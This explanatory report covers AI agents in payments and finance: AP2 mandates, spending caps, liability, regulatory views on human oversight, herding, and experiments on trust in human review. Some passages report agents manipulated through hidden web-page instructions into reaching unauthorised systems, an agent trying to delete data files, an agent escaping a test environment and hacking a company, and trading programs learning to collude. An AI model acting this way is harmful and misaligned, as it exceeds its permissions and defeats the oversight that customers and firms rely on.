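In September 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for proving to shops and payment firms what a customer has allowed an agent to do. More than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, says such rules are needed because today's payment systems assume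 that a person is present at checkout and offer little support for delegating authority to software or proving what the user intended.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds products and places the order. The credential provider, which might be a digital wallet, holds the customer's means of payment. The merchant sells the goods, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is a screen where the customer reads and signs the mandate, and it must run on predictable code with no language model.

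Worldline, a payment processor, gives the example of a customer who wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers from a particular shop the moment they go on sale next Tuesday, provided they cost less than €250. Under version 0.2, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into two draft mandates. The checkout mandate covers what it may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. These mandates are "open", meaning they contain limits instead of a finished order.
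2. The customer reads both on the trusted surface and signs them digitally. The mandates identify the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. On Tuesday, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout listing the sneakers and their price.
4. The agent creates "closed" mandates for that exact checkout and signs them with its key. They contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the order.
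5. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares the payment with the customer's limits. A card network may do the same. If everything matches, the agent receives a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the order against the checkout mandate. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order and takes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

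If the customer is present, they see the finished checkout and sign that instead, so they are a human in the loop in the usual sense.

AP2's main strength is that the agent doesn't enforce its own limits. If the agent tries to buy a €400 pair by mistake, the credential provider's code should block the purchase, just as a pre-trade control stops an oversized order regardless of the trading model's output. The protocol treats any agent as a potential attacker, which is sensible because a criminal may have manipulated it. But it lets one company play several or all of the five roles, so a single fault at that company could affect both the agent and the checks on it.

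The first step is another weak point, because the agent drafts the mandate that authorizes it to buy. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the customer wants. If it writes "any sneakers" when the customer wanted the limited edition, only the customer can catch the error, by reading the mandate before signing. People often click through payment warnings without reading them, and they may do the same with a page of shopping conditions.

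The protocol also bars an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that it can't buy several things with one permission. The agent must follow this rule itself, but it is the one participant that the others have reason to distrust, so the credential provider would be wise to keep its own record of used mandates.

### What agents do by late 2026

The first version of AP2 focused on card payments with the customer present. Version 0.2 added purchases made while the customer is absent, and the protocol now supports bank transfers and stablecoins (cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value), according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026). By May 2026, Google had handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. A working group chaired by Mastercard and Visa is developing common standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's framework for proving what a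 user agreed to. Both card networks have also run their own agent-payment schemes since 2025, Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce. These schemes give the agent a token instead of the card number, and the network can restrict or cancel the token without replacing the card.

A standard can be published before many people use it. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reported in her June speech *Agents of change* that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still carried out the transactions. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that last step. Some software already buys things by itself, as with the service described earlier, where the median payment was $0.007, but such small purchases are very different from booking a family holiday.

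Banks use agents more behind the scenes. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as existing uses. The Bank of England's October survey found that very few firms let agents act with little human involvement.

Robo-advisers, online services that build a portfolio and rebalance it to match a customer's goals, have traded with ordinary customers' advance permission for more than 15 years, mostly by following fixed rules. There is much less public evidence about how many people let an AI agent choose their trades. *Response to Consultation*, by Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reports that agents have spread into wealth management, often at lightly regulated firms that aren't banks, but gives no figures. Breeden said that professional trading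 firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

Suppose a customer lets an agent make payments of up to £100 without approval. The agent then makes forty payments of £90, and £3,600 leaves the account without the customer seeing any of them. The agent might have kept reordering because it wrongly registered each order as failed, or a fraudster who knew the limit might have kept the payments just below it.

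A cumulative cap applies to the total instead. If the cap is £300, the first three payments total £270, which is under it. The fourth would take the total to £360, so the bank has to ask the customer first.

The result also depends on when the total returns to zero. The table shows what happens to the same forty payments under different rules:

| Rule | Payments the customer must approve | Most that leaves between approvals |
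|---|---|---|
| Approval for any payment above £100 | 0 | £3,600 |
| £300 cap, reset after each approval | 10 | £270 |
| £1,000 cap, reset after each approval | 3 | £990 |
| £300 cap, reset every midnight, with three payments a day | 0 | £3,600 |
| Approval for every payment | 40 | £0 |

A cap that resets every night offers no protection, because the agent spends only £270 a day and finishes in two weeks. Resetting the cap after each approval works better, but the customer then has to choose between more interruptions and a larger possible loss. A very low cap may backfire if it makes them approve everything out of habit.

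Someone also has to keep track of the total spent. A shop can't do it, because it doesn't see what the agent buys elsewhere. A credential provider can count the payments it handles, but a customer with two digital wallets would have two separate totals. The same problem arises if each agent has its own cap. Five agents with a £300 cap each could spend £1,500 between them before anyone had to approve anything. The customer's bank is often best placed to keep a single total, which should include pending payments.

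A cap on total spending still allows many purchases when each one is tiny. At $0.007 each, an agent could make almost 43,000 purchases before reaching $300. The loss would be only $300, but the shop would have thousands of orders to reverse, so a limit on the number of payments is useful too. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit if they define exactly how software should evaluate each one.

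The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions "above a certain value". Read literally, this applies to single transactions, so it has the same gap as the £100 limit. The draft also recommends audit trails of agents' transactions, which would reveal the forty payments, but only after the money had gone.

### Consent, disputes and liability

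Breeden expects agent payments to cause the most difficulty in regulation and industry standards. She asks how users can securely give consent, especially to several transactions at once, and who is liable when a payment is mistaken or fraudulent.

AP2 helps provide evidence in a dispute. The firms can gather the signed mandates and receipts, and an investigator can recalculate the hash of the checkout and confirm that each receipt matches its mandate. The investigator can then establish what the customer signed and what each firm saw. The AP2 specification doesn't cover how to settle the dispute or how long firms must keep the records.

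The evidence is most useful when an agent has exceeded its limits. If the customer allowed €250 and the shop received €400, someone failed to make a required check, and the records should show who.

Signed mandates are less helpful to a customer whose agent stayed within its limits but bought the wrong thing. Suppose the sneakers arrive three sizes too small because the mandate didn't mention a size. Every firm did its job, and the signature proves that the customer agreed to the terms. This is easy to fix if the shop accepts returns, but harder if the agent booked a non-refundable flight on the wrong date. Firms may use signed mandates to refuse refunds, much as some British banks refused to refund customers who had ignored fraud warnings.

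Criminals can deceive an agent by setting up a fake shop or hiding instructions in a web page it reads. DIGIT reports that when a large life insurer tested AI agents, people could manipulate them into trying to reach systems the agents weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. British banks must reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a payment. It is less clear what should happen if a fraudster tricks the agent without the customer's knowledge. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents.

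The party that bears a loss has the strongest reason to prevent it. If customers bear it, banks and technology firms have little incentive to offer good limits, but if banks bear it, they may block agents they can't assess. The company that built the agent can do the most to stop it misreading instructions, but refund rules aimed at banks and payment firms may not cover that company. A fair arrangement would probably divide liability by cause. The firm that skipped a check would pay when an agent breached its mandate, and the agent's provider would pay for at least some of the errors the agent made within its mandate.

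Banks may also find it harder to spot fraud. Their models rely on signs such as an unfamiliar phone or an unusual time of day, which mean little when software does the shopping from a data centre. PayPal warns that without a common standard, fraud models will receive inconsistent data and it will be unclear which firm is accountable. One remedy is to ask the customer to confirm a doubtful payment. The first version of AP2 supported such "step-up" challenges, in which a user or merchant can ask for extra confirmation. These work only if the purchase can wait, so an agent may miss out on sneakers that sell out in seconds.

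### Do regulators want a human in the loop?

Regulators' statements about human oversight can seem contradictory. In November 2025, Dominic Holland (2025), the FCA's director of market oversight, called a human in the loop "essential" for safe and responsible AI in *Composing the future*. Seven months later, Breeden said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic".

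A firm could satisfy both Holland and Breeden by letting an agent trade within limits and having skilled staff review its behaviour. Holland was talking largely about market surveillance, and his reason was that a profit-seeking machine may fail to recognise conduct that an analyst would know was deceptive. An analyst can look for such conduct in the records after trading. Breeden rejected the idea that a person could approve every action.

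Taken literally, however, Holland's words would rule out much of the algorithmic trading that the FCA already allows, because nobody approves those orders one by one. He probably meant human oversight more generally, but the loose wording can do harm if it leads a firm to add an approval button that staff press out of habit.

The Bank of England and the FCA jointly run an AI Consortium of people from banks, technology firms and universities. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members noting in February that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in markets. One member thought that errors might become harder to detect as firms use more AI, and that it might become necessary to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time, rather than its outputs. Some members asked whether AI-driven markets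 pose risks that ordinary algorithmic trading doesn't. Others replied that AI systems are less predictable, since the same input can produce different outputs, and that their scale also matters. The minutes reflect members' personal views, so they aren't evidence of what either regulator will do.

Firms made a similar case at separate roundtables with the Bank that month. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), they urged a shift towards testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes, and said that traditional checks on each model "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply. Firms have an interest in this conclusion because they save money when they need fewer reviewers, but the staffing calculations for payments suggest that they are right about the problem.

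### What the Financial Stability Board changed

The Financial Stability Board took a middle position in its final guidance of 15 October 2026, with people approving some of an agent's actions but not all. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers in advance for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

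The June draft made more specific suggestions. Firms could give each agent its own identifier, list the actions it must never take, and keep it away from outside systems until they are confident it can use them safely. They could also look for signs that oversight isn't working, such as staff who approve every recommendation without changes. If staff constantly override the agent, it may be pursuing the wrong goals. The FSB accepted in the draft that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, although people and firms would remain accountable.

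The draft suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. This conflicts with AP2's autonomous mode, which is designed to let agents make purchases in the user's absence. Both can apply at once, because the guidance is for financial institutions, while a technology company may run a shopping agent. A bank could therefore deny its own agents direct access to payment systems and still receive thousands of orders a day from agents it doesn't control.

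The final version also dropped the draft's line about treating agents as "synthetic employees". It asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This seems an improvement. An employee who may spend £100 without asking would probably realise that forty payments of £90 defeat the purpose of the limit. An agent might not, so the firm has to state a limit on the total. The firm also can't deter an agent, as it can an employee, by threatening to dismiss it.

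Recent incidents have made regulators more cautious. According to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident supports placing spending limits in systems that an agent can't alter, though it didn't involve payments.

### Who has to justify autonomy?

Industry and consumer groups mainly disagree about what should happen when a rule is unclear. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, wants guidance to stay proportionate and based on principles, and doesn't want regulators to turn the Financial Stability Board's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. Proportionate guidance would let a firm with a simple, low-risk agent avoid controls designed for a large bank.

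Better Markets wants a strong presumption against full autonomy whenever an agent handles customers' money or makes decisions with legal consequences for them. A firm would have to document a compelling reason for letting the agent act alone. A named senior person would be accountable for the outcome, even if nobody could explain a particular decision by the agent, and could not pass that responsibility to a supplier. The group's main concern is speed, since an agent can cause widespread harm before anyone can intervene. It also fears that firms will use "proportionality" as an excuse to do less.

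A presumption against autonomy wouldn't necessarily require a person to approve each payment. A bank could probably justify a grocery agent with an £80 weekly cap, an approved list of shops and an easy way to get refunds. It would have much more trouble justifying an agent that could send a customer's savings to a new payee. A careful bank might reach the same decisions under GFMA's approach. The two approaches would differ most at careless firms, because the presumption would make them justify an agent's autonomy in advance, while GFMA's approach might let them wait until after a loss.

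The newest American guidance is closer to GFMA's view. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent presidential order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the level of human involvement may depend on factors such as an action's possible consequences, how easily a bank can reverse it and how many actions there are. These factors closely resemble the tests for which financial decisions suit human review. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

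It addresses agents directly, unlike the model-risk guidance that US regulators issued in April. It also mentions outside agents that use a bank's channels, which would include a customer's shopping agent. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank should therefore pay more attention to what an agent is allowed to do than to how advanced it is.

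### Stopping an agent without stopping payments

Kill switches become harder to use as more people depend on agents. Members of the Bank of England's consortium discussed how agents may shorten decision times, which could leave people too little time to escalate a problem and stop the system. Some also worried that a kill switch could itself do damage, for example if shutting down a faulty system also blocked payments across the financial system.

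Suppose a million people use the same agent to pay their rent and bills, and it develops a fault on the last day of the month. If banks block the agent entirely, they stop the faulty payments but also make many customers miss their rent. Banks could reduce this harm by blocking only payments to new payees or payments above a customer's usual amount.

The FSB's draft describes a gradual version in which control passes from the system back to people. That requires enough people to take over, and the earlier staffing example showed that even one payment a second can keep 300 reviewers busy. Asking each customer to approve their own payments until the bank had fixed the fault would be more practical. Banks would need to test this in advance, because customers who haven't made a payment themselves for a year may have forgotten how.

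### What happens when many agents trade in the same market?

A mandate limits one agent, but agents can also cause trouble collectively. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of selling a share when a certain kind of news arrives. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that more than 20 will sell is less than 1 in 1,000. If they all use the same model and instructions, and so always make the same choice, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will sell. A wave of selling is then far more likely, even though each agent is no more likely to sell than before.

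Human approval might not prevent this. Each of the 100 investors would see a single reasonable sale, well within the agreed limits, and wouldn't know that 99 others were about to approve the same one. Better Markets therefore argues that practices aimed at individual firms can't control herding, and wants regulators to monitor how many firms rely on similar models and strategies.

The Bank of England is studying the problem in Project Logos with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project places agents based on language models in a simulated financial market and observes their behaviour. Breeden said in June that it aims to find out which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding, but she gave no results. Researchers could change one feature at a time in such a simulation, for instance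 by giving every agent the same model but different instructions. If different instructions were enough to prevent herding, firms could keep using the same few AI suppliers with less risk.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) offers some early evidence from another simulation. Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models take part in a classic trading experiment, in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than human participants had, so they copied one another less. But the researchers could induce them to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit.

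This result is more reassuring about imitation than about shared information. Traders in the experiment receive separate clues, but real agents may read the same news and interpret it with the same model. They could then all sell at once without copying anyone.

Simulated agents can also learn to cooperate at other traders' expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that trading programs that learned by trial and error could end up competing less aggressively and earning higher profits, without communicating or being told to collude. Their programs were much simpler than language-model agents, and a simulated market leaves out many of the firms and rules that might stop this behaviour.

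Real crashes are harder to interpret. Better Markets cites a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025 as evidence of the danger. It led to about $19.3 billion in forced liquidations, in which an exchange automatically closes a trader's position when the money backing it runs too low. The crash shows how automatic sales can trigger more sales, but fixed rules can produce that effect without AI, so it is weak evidence of how AI agents would behave.

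Simulations could also test remedies. Breeden suggests market-wide guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also raises the possibility of building public goals into the agents' objectives. An agent might, for example, sell more slowly when prices were falling fast. A firm that did this alone could lose money if its competitors sold first, so regulators would probably have to require it of all firms.

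## Does human oversight make people trust financial AI, and should it?

People are sometimes more willing to use financial AI when a person is involved, but they don't reliably see its decisions as fairer. In some experiments, the increase in willingness depended little on how much that person could improve the result. Oversight can therefore lead people to trust a system more than they should, so the evidence available to customers, staff and supervisors matters.

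### Trust, reliance and reliability

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A customer may distrust a bank's fraud model and still rely on it, because every payment goes through it. Another may say they trust a robo-adviser but never give it money to invest. Whether people should rely on a system is a separate question, which depends on how often it is right and how much its mistakes cost.

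*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Following the right share of its advice isn't enough. Suppose an AI tool gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations on loans, and 80 are right. Three loan officers use it, and whenever they reject its advice, they do the opposite.

| Loan officer | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
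|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Follows 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Can often tell good advice from bad | 76 | 5 | 91 |

The second officer follows the same percentage of the tool's advice as the tool gets right, and does worst. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad should follow all of it if the tool is more accurate than their own judgment, and none of it otherwise. A reviewer can improve on the tool only by recognizing which advice is wrong.

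Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies published since 2018 that objectively measured this ability in people working with AI. Twenty of them used novices, so they are weak evidence about bank staff. Attempts to improve the ability helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

### What people say in surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey of trust in AI. A University of Melbourne team ran it with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. More than 48,000 people in 47 countries answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. When asked "How willing are you to trust AI", 46% were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The survey also asked about particular uses, such as healthcare and human resources, but not finance.

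In the survey, 84% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if humans could intervene to correct, override or challenge its output. But people agreed with nearly everything on the list, including the right to opt out of data use (86%), monitoring of accuracy (84%), clear accountability (82%) and assurance by an independent third party (74%). Nobody had to choose between a human reviewer and a faster payment, so the survey may overstate demand for human oversight. The item also combined a reviewer's power to override the system with a customer's power to challenge it, which have quite different effects.

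Surveys about finance have similar findings but give less detail. PCBB's *AI Adoption Is Rising, but Human Trust Still Rules* (2026) reports a PwC finding that three in four customers want people involved in loan approvals. Xu and Qi's *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?* found in an experiment that customers generally preferred human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy, but accepted an algorithm more readily when they could understand it. In Britain, the FCA's *AI consumer research* found that 16% of consumers use AI for their personal finances, mostly to explain or compare things rather than to make decisions for them.

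People's stated trust in AI often doesn't match how they use it. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, while the share of employees using it at work rose. Across the whole 2024 sample, trust and use had a correlation of 0.48, so differences in trust account for only about 23% of the differences in use. Low stated trust evidently doesn't make people check AI output, since two in three employees said they had relied on it without evaluating it. Over half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work.

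### What customers do when a person is involved

The most useful experiment on investment advice, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), compared how closely customers of a large European savings bank followed advice from AI alone and advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments, and were better off financially as a result.

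Yang and colleagues concluded that people followed the advice mainly because human involvement made it more emotionally appealing, not because they thought the banker had improved it. This worked out well because the advice was good, but the same appeal could presumably lead people to follow bad advice too.

A human contact may influence customers even if they never speak to that person. Business Report's *How providing a human touch online can pay dividends* describes a real-world experiment in which approved loan applicants were far more likely to take the loan if their messages included a human contact. The contact was there to help and had no role in checking the lender's decision.

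Merely telling people that a bank employee oversees an algorithm may achieve much less. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan it had refused. They randomly varied four parts of the story:

- whether software decided alone, or an employee checked the cases in which it had low confidence
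- whether Kim received an explanation
- whether Kim could appeal, either by giving the same decision-maker new information or by asking a different person to decide afresh
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The right to appeal had a strong effect, whatever its kind. Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, but didn't make the appeal seem more valuable.

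Appeals did not fully satisfy people. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to have a say at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the first kind and −0.65 with the second. Many also wanted more human involvement even when an employee already checked the doubtful cases. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not, and count a supervised machine as a machine.

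The same lead researcher got a more favourable result outside finance. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a person working with AI as more able and more benevolent than AI alone, and those who saw the decision-maker as able tended to see the process as fairer.

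These results could both be true. The savings bank study measured whether real customers followed advice, while the loan experiment measured whether onlookers thought a refusal was fair. People may like having a human adviser when deciding what to do with their own money, but care more about being able to appeal after a refusal.

### What makes staff rely on a model

Staff see more of a model's decisions than any customer does, but they may see an unrepresentative selection. At the imaginary bank in the staffing example, the fraud model sorts about 99% of payments correctly, yet 92.6% of the alerts that reach an analyst are false. An analyst who judged the model by those alerts alone would greatly underestimate its accuracy.

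This could matter because people judge algorithms harshly after seeing them make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe their earlier finding that most people chose an algorithm's forecasts over their own until they saw it err. After that, they tended to prefer human forecasts, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. The 2016 paper tested whether giving people a little control over the algorithm's forecasts would change this.

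Participants predicted how real high-school students had ranked, on a scale of 100, on a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 places on average. In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 places, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73% did.

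The second study, with 816 people, varied the amount of control:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 places | 68% |
| 5 places | 71% |
| 10 places | 71% |

People were nearly as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two places as when they could adjust them by ten, even though a two-place adjustment could barely reduce an average error of 17.5. People who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, because more of them used it. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to think it forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again.

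A bank with a good model could use this finding to persuade reluctant staff to adopt it. But the model in these studies was better than the participants, so relying on it more helped them. With a worse model, the same token control might have done harm.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments since 2020 and concludes that simple accounts of algorithm aversion don't fit the evidence. Managers therefore can't assume that their staff trust a model too little or too much without measuring that trust.

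*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in lending that suggests how well-calibrated staff behave. Loan evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either did alone, mainly because the evaluators overrode the algorithm when they noticed it contradicting itself. Evaluators needed a specific reason to doubt a particular case, since general scepticism did not help and those who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

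Staff also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *The confidence equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, recommends a dashboard that compares an employee's predictions with the AI's and with what happened. Its example is a logistics coordinator who learns to override the AI's delivery times in bad weather. This would be harder for fraud teams because they often get no such feedback, though planted test cases could provide some.

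### What supervisors can check

A supervisor mostly sees what a firm reports about itself, such as its policies, test results and annual assessments, along with any incidents too large to hide. It rarely sees individual decisions, but unlike customers and staff, it can compare firms.

EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, told the Financial Stability Board in 2026 that it often finds a gap between what firms attest and what their evidence supports. It wants firms to judge oversight by what happens to the affected customers as well as by whether staff followed a process. EthicAI would gain business if firms needed more outside assessment. But Knight Capital certified its controls only months before they failed, which suggests the gap is real.

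The company also cites research on recruitment software by Britain's data protection regulator, which found that organisations routinely described their tools as supporting human decisions when nobody was meaningfully overseeing them. A supervisor who asked only whether a person was involved would have been told yes. It would be more useful to ask a bank how many of the last 200 planted frauds its analysts caught.

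### How oversight can raise trust or lower it

Oversight can raise trust by giving customers someone to hold responsible and a way to get mistakes corrected. It can also prevent some serious errors, but customers rarely see this benefit because they may not know that an analyst stopped a bad payment.

Customers do notice the delays. In the simulation of Brazil's payment system, the analysts delayed about six honest payments for every attempted fraud. Most customers who encounter a bank's human oversight are therefore honest people waiting for a payment, and a few of them are then wrongly refused. The review may make these customers trust the bank less.

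Some people also value the lack of human involvement. In the loan experiment, 47 of the 267 participants said a process without people could be quick, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias. Oversight slightly lowered participants' ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was, but Yurrita and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

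The concern about consistency has some basis. Reviewers differ, so two customers who send similar payments could get different answers depending on who is on shift. In the 2021 fraud experiment, analysts agreed with one another less once they saw the model's score. HIIG points out that in lending, several employees usually step in at different stages, and the front-desk employee the applicant meets is not the risk analyst. A customer may therefore trust a bank because of a helpful employee who has no influence over its model.

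### Does a nominal reviewer create unearned trust?

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, lists several jobs a human in the loop may do. Some are substantial, such as correcting errors. Another is simply to signal, by being there, that someone has done some regulatory work. Ben Green objects to oversight policies because this signal can make a flawed system acceptable.

The experiments partly support the worry. Customers at the savings bank followed a banker's advice more, but not because they thought it was more accurate. In the forecasting studies, a nearly useless amount of control produced almost as much acceptance as a larger amount. In the loan experiment, however, describing a human overseer did not increase perceived fairness, so people don't respond to every mention of a human.

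A reviewer who increases reliance has to catch some errors just to stop the number of people harmed from growing:

*people harmed = people who follow the advice × share of advice that is bad × share of bad advice the reviewer misses*

Suppose 1,000 customers receive investment advice, 4% of it is bad, and half of them follow it when it comes from AI alone, so 20 customers follow bad advice. If a reviewer's name on the advice raises the share who follow it to 75%, but the reviewer catches nothing, 30 customers follow bad advice. The reviewer would have to catch a third of the bad advice to return the number to 20. In the first fraud experiment, analysts who saw the model's score caught only a quarter of the frauds, less than the third needed here.

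But the nominal reviewer also leads 240 more customers to follow good advice. If the average piece of good advice helps as much as the average piece of bad advice hurts, customers gain overall, as they did at the savings bank. Unearned trust becomes dangerous when the model gets worse. If the share of bad advice rose from 4% to 40%, the reviewer's name would be just as reassuring, and 300 customers would follow bad advice, compared with 200 if no reviewer were named.

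None of these experiments compared how much the same customers trust a capable reviewer and a nominal one. A bank could test this by telling one group of customers only that a person reviews the advice, and telling another group what share of errors that person catches. If both groups trusted the advice equally, whatever the catch rate, then the reviewer's mere presence would be persuading them. Until someone shows that trust depends on how well the reviewer performs, a bank that advertises human review should also publish the catch rate.

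### Refunds, track records, audits and explanations

A refund reduces how much a customer needs to trust the system, because a customer who gets back all the money lost to a mistake has no direct loss, however good or poor the model is. But a refund can't make up for every kind of harm, and the customer still has to trust the bank to pay. In the Melbourne survey, confidence in institutions and legal safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI, well ahead of the benefits people expected from it, which suggests that trust in institutions such as the bank matters. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't establish that promising refunds would raise trust.

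Track records are the most direct evidence of reliability, but a single customer's experience is far too small a sample. If a bank wrongly blocks one honest payment in 500, a customer who makes 300 payments has a 55% chance of never being blocked, and so can't tell the bank from one that blocks one in 50,000. The bank processes millions of payments, so it can easily tell these rates apart and could publish its figures. It should also publish how well staff do without the model, since people tend to judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than their own.

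An *independent audit* can examine records that customers never see. It was the least popular safeguard in the Melbourne survey, perhaps because people know little about what auditors do. Audits also vary in what they test. EthicAI points out that certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers a firm's management system and does not test whether oversight of a particular model works. A customer could easily mistake the certificate for proof that the oversight works.

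Explanations help people understand a decision, but can also make them too confident. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports an online experiment in which consumers tried to spot errors in credit decisions. Extra information made them more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. Seeing an overview of the data it had used helped them challenge flaws in its logic, but made them worse at noticing errors in the data, as Financial Institutions News' *FCA researches explanations to consumers on AI outputs* (2025) reports.

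Other experiments found similar problems. In a loan-approval game, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that people often assumed a decision was fair if they could understand it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), a hiring experiment with 752 participants, found that people trusted AI more when they saw its reasoning, but made less use of knowledge that only they had. That is a serious drawback for reviewers, who are often useful mainly because they know something the model doesn't.

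The table compares these options for decisions that take less than a second:

| Reason to trust the system | Available for a decision made in under a second? | Effect on trust in the studies above | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Only if the firm delays the decision | Raised reliance on investment advice; no effect on perceived fairness of a loan refusal | Can reassure people without catching errors |
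| Appeal | Yes, afterwards | Made a loan refusal seem clearly fairer | Comes after the harm, and some people never appeal |
| Refund | Yes, afterwards | Not tested | Covers money, but not every consequence |
| Track record | Yes, from past decisions | Seeing errors put people off even a superior model | May not reveal rare failures or new kinds of fraud |
| Independent audit | Yes, before or after | 74% said it would make them more willing to trust AI | Customers can't judge the auditor |
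| Explanation | Yes, afterwards | Made the bank's information seem fairer; mixed effect on spotting errors | Can persuade without informing |

For instant payments, refunds and appeals seem a better basis for customers' trust than human review, because they also cover the payments that no person sees, which are the vast majority. This is an inference from slower decisions, though. Kim waited a few hours for an answer about the loan, and the savings bank's customers had time to think about their investments. Someone paying in a shop may care much more about speed and much less about who checked the payment.

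The evidence applies even less directly to fast trading, where the people who need to trust an algorithm are mostly professionals. A pension fund can compare the prices its broker's algorithm obtained with market prices over thousands of orders, so it has a far better track record to judge by than a bank customer does. But it can learn little from ordinary orders about the risk of a rare fault like Knight's. To judge that risk, the fund would need to know whether the broker's position limits can block an order and when someone last tested them.
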